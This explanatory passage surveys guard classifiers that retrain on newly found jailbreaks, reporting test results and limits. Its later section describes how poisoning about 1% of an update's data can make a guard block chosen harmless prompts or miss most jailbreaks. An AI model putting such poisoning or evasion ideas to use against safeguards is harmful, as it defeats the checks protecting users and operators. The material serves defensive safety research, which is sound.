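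### Language-model safeguards that learn from attacks

Companies that offer language models face repeated attacks of the kind Goodfellow described. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse, and people who find one can reuse or adapt it. Many services therefore screen prompts with a separate classifier, called a guard.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that the operator update the guard as soon as they discover a new jailbreak. Another language model writes many variations of the jailbreak, and the operator trains the guard on these together with harmless prompts. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) state in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses this approach in its production safeguards.

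Unlike a transductive defense, this update cannot block the prompts that triggered it, because the guard has already let them through. It protects against later uses of the same idea. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognize successful jailbreaks afterward, and they warn that fast updates may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage.

The tests covered six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. After the guard had seen one example of each kind, new jailbreaks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions, for example with a different encoding or additional instructions, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Writing more variations reduced the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. The guard blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

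The researchers chose the modified jailbreaks in advance, so these tests did not include an attacker who studied the updated guard or predicted the update. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it. The large reductions are good evidence that the guard generalizes from a few examples, but they do not measure its robustness to attackers who anticipate the update.

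Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) treats unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and learns from them. In tests with ten known jailbreak methods, it blocked every attack after a median of two updates. It still scored 85% on earlier data, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, compared with 80% for an existing guard updated the same way. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) learns from outside sources as well as its own results, and both reportedly improve detection.

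*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a deployed guard, a small language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. A system monitors live traffic and starts an update after confirming a new type of jailbreak or a harmful subject that the guard doesn't cover. The study follows the guard through six updates covering three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects.

Learning from live traffic gives attackers some influence over the training data. Huang and colleagues showed that poisoning 1% of the data in a Rapid Response update could make the guard block up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless prompt or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. An operator can test an update on trusted examples before releasing it, but an effect limited to one subject or format might barely change the average accuracy.

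*DARWIN* (2026) takes its training attacks from an automated attacker that the defender runs and keeps improving. Its guard detected 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks. Users have no direct way to poison the training attacks, but the guard can be slow to adapt to a real jailbreak if the automated attacker hasn't generated a similar one.
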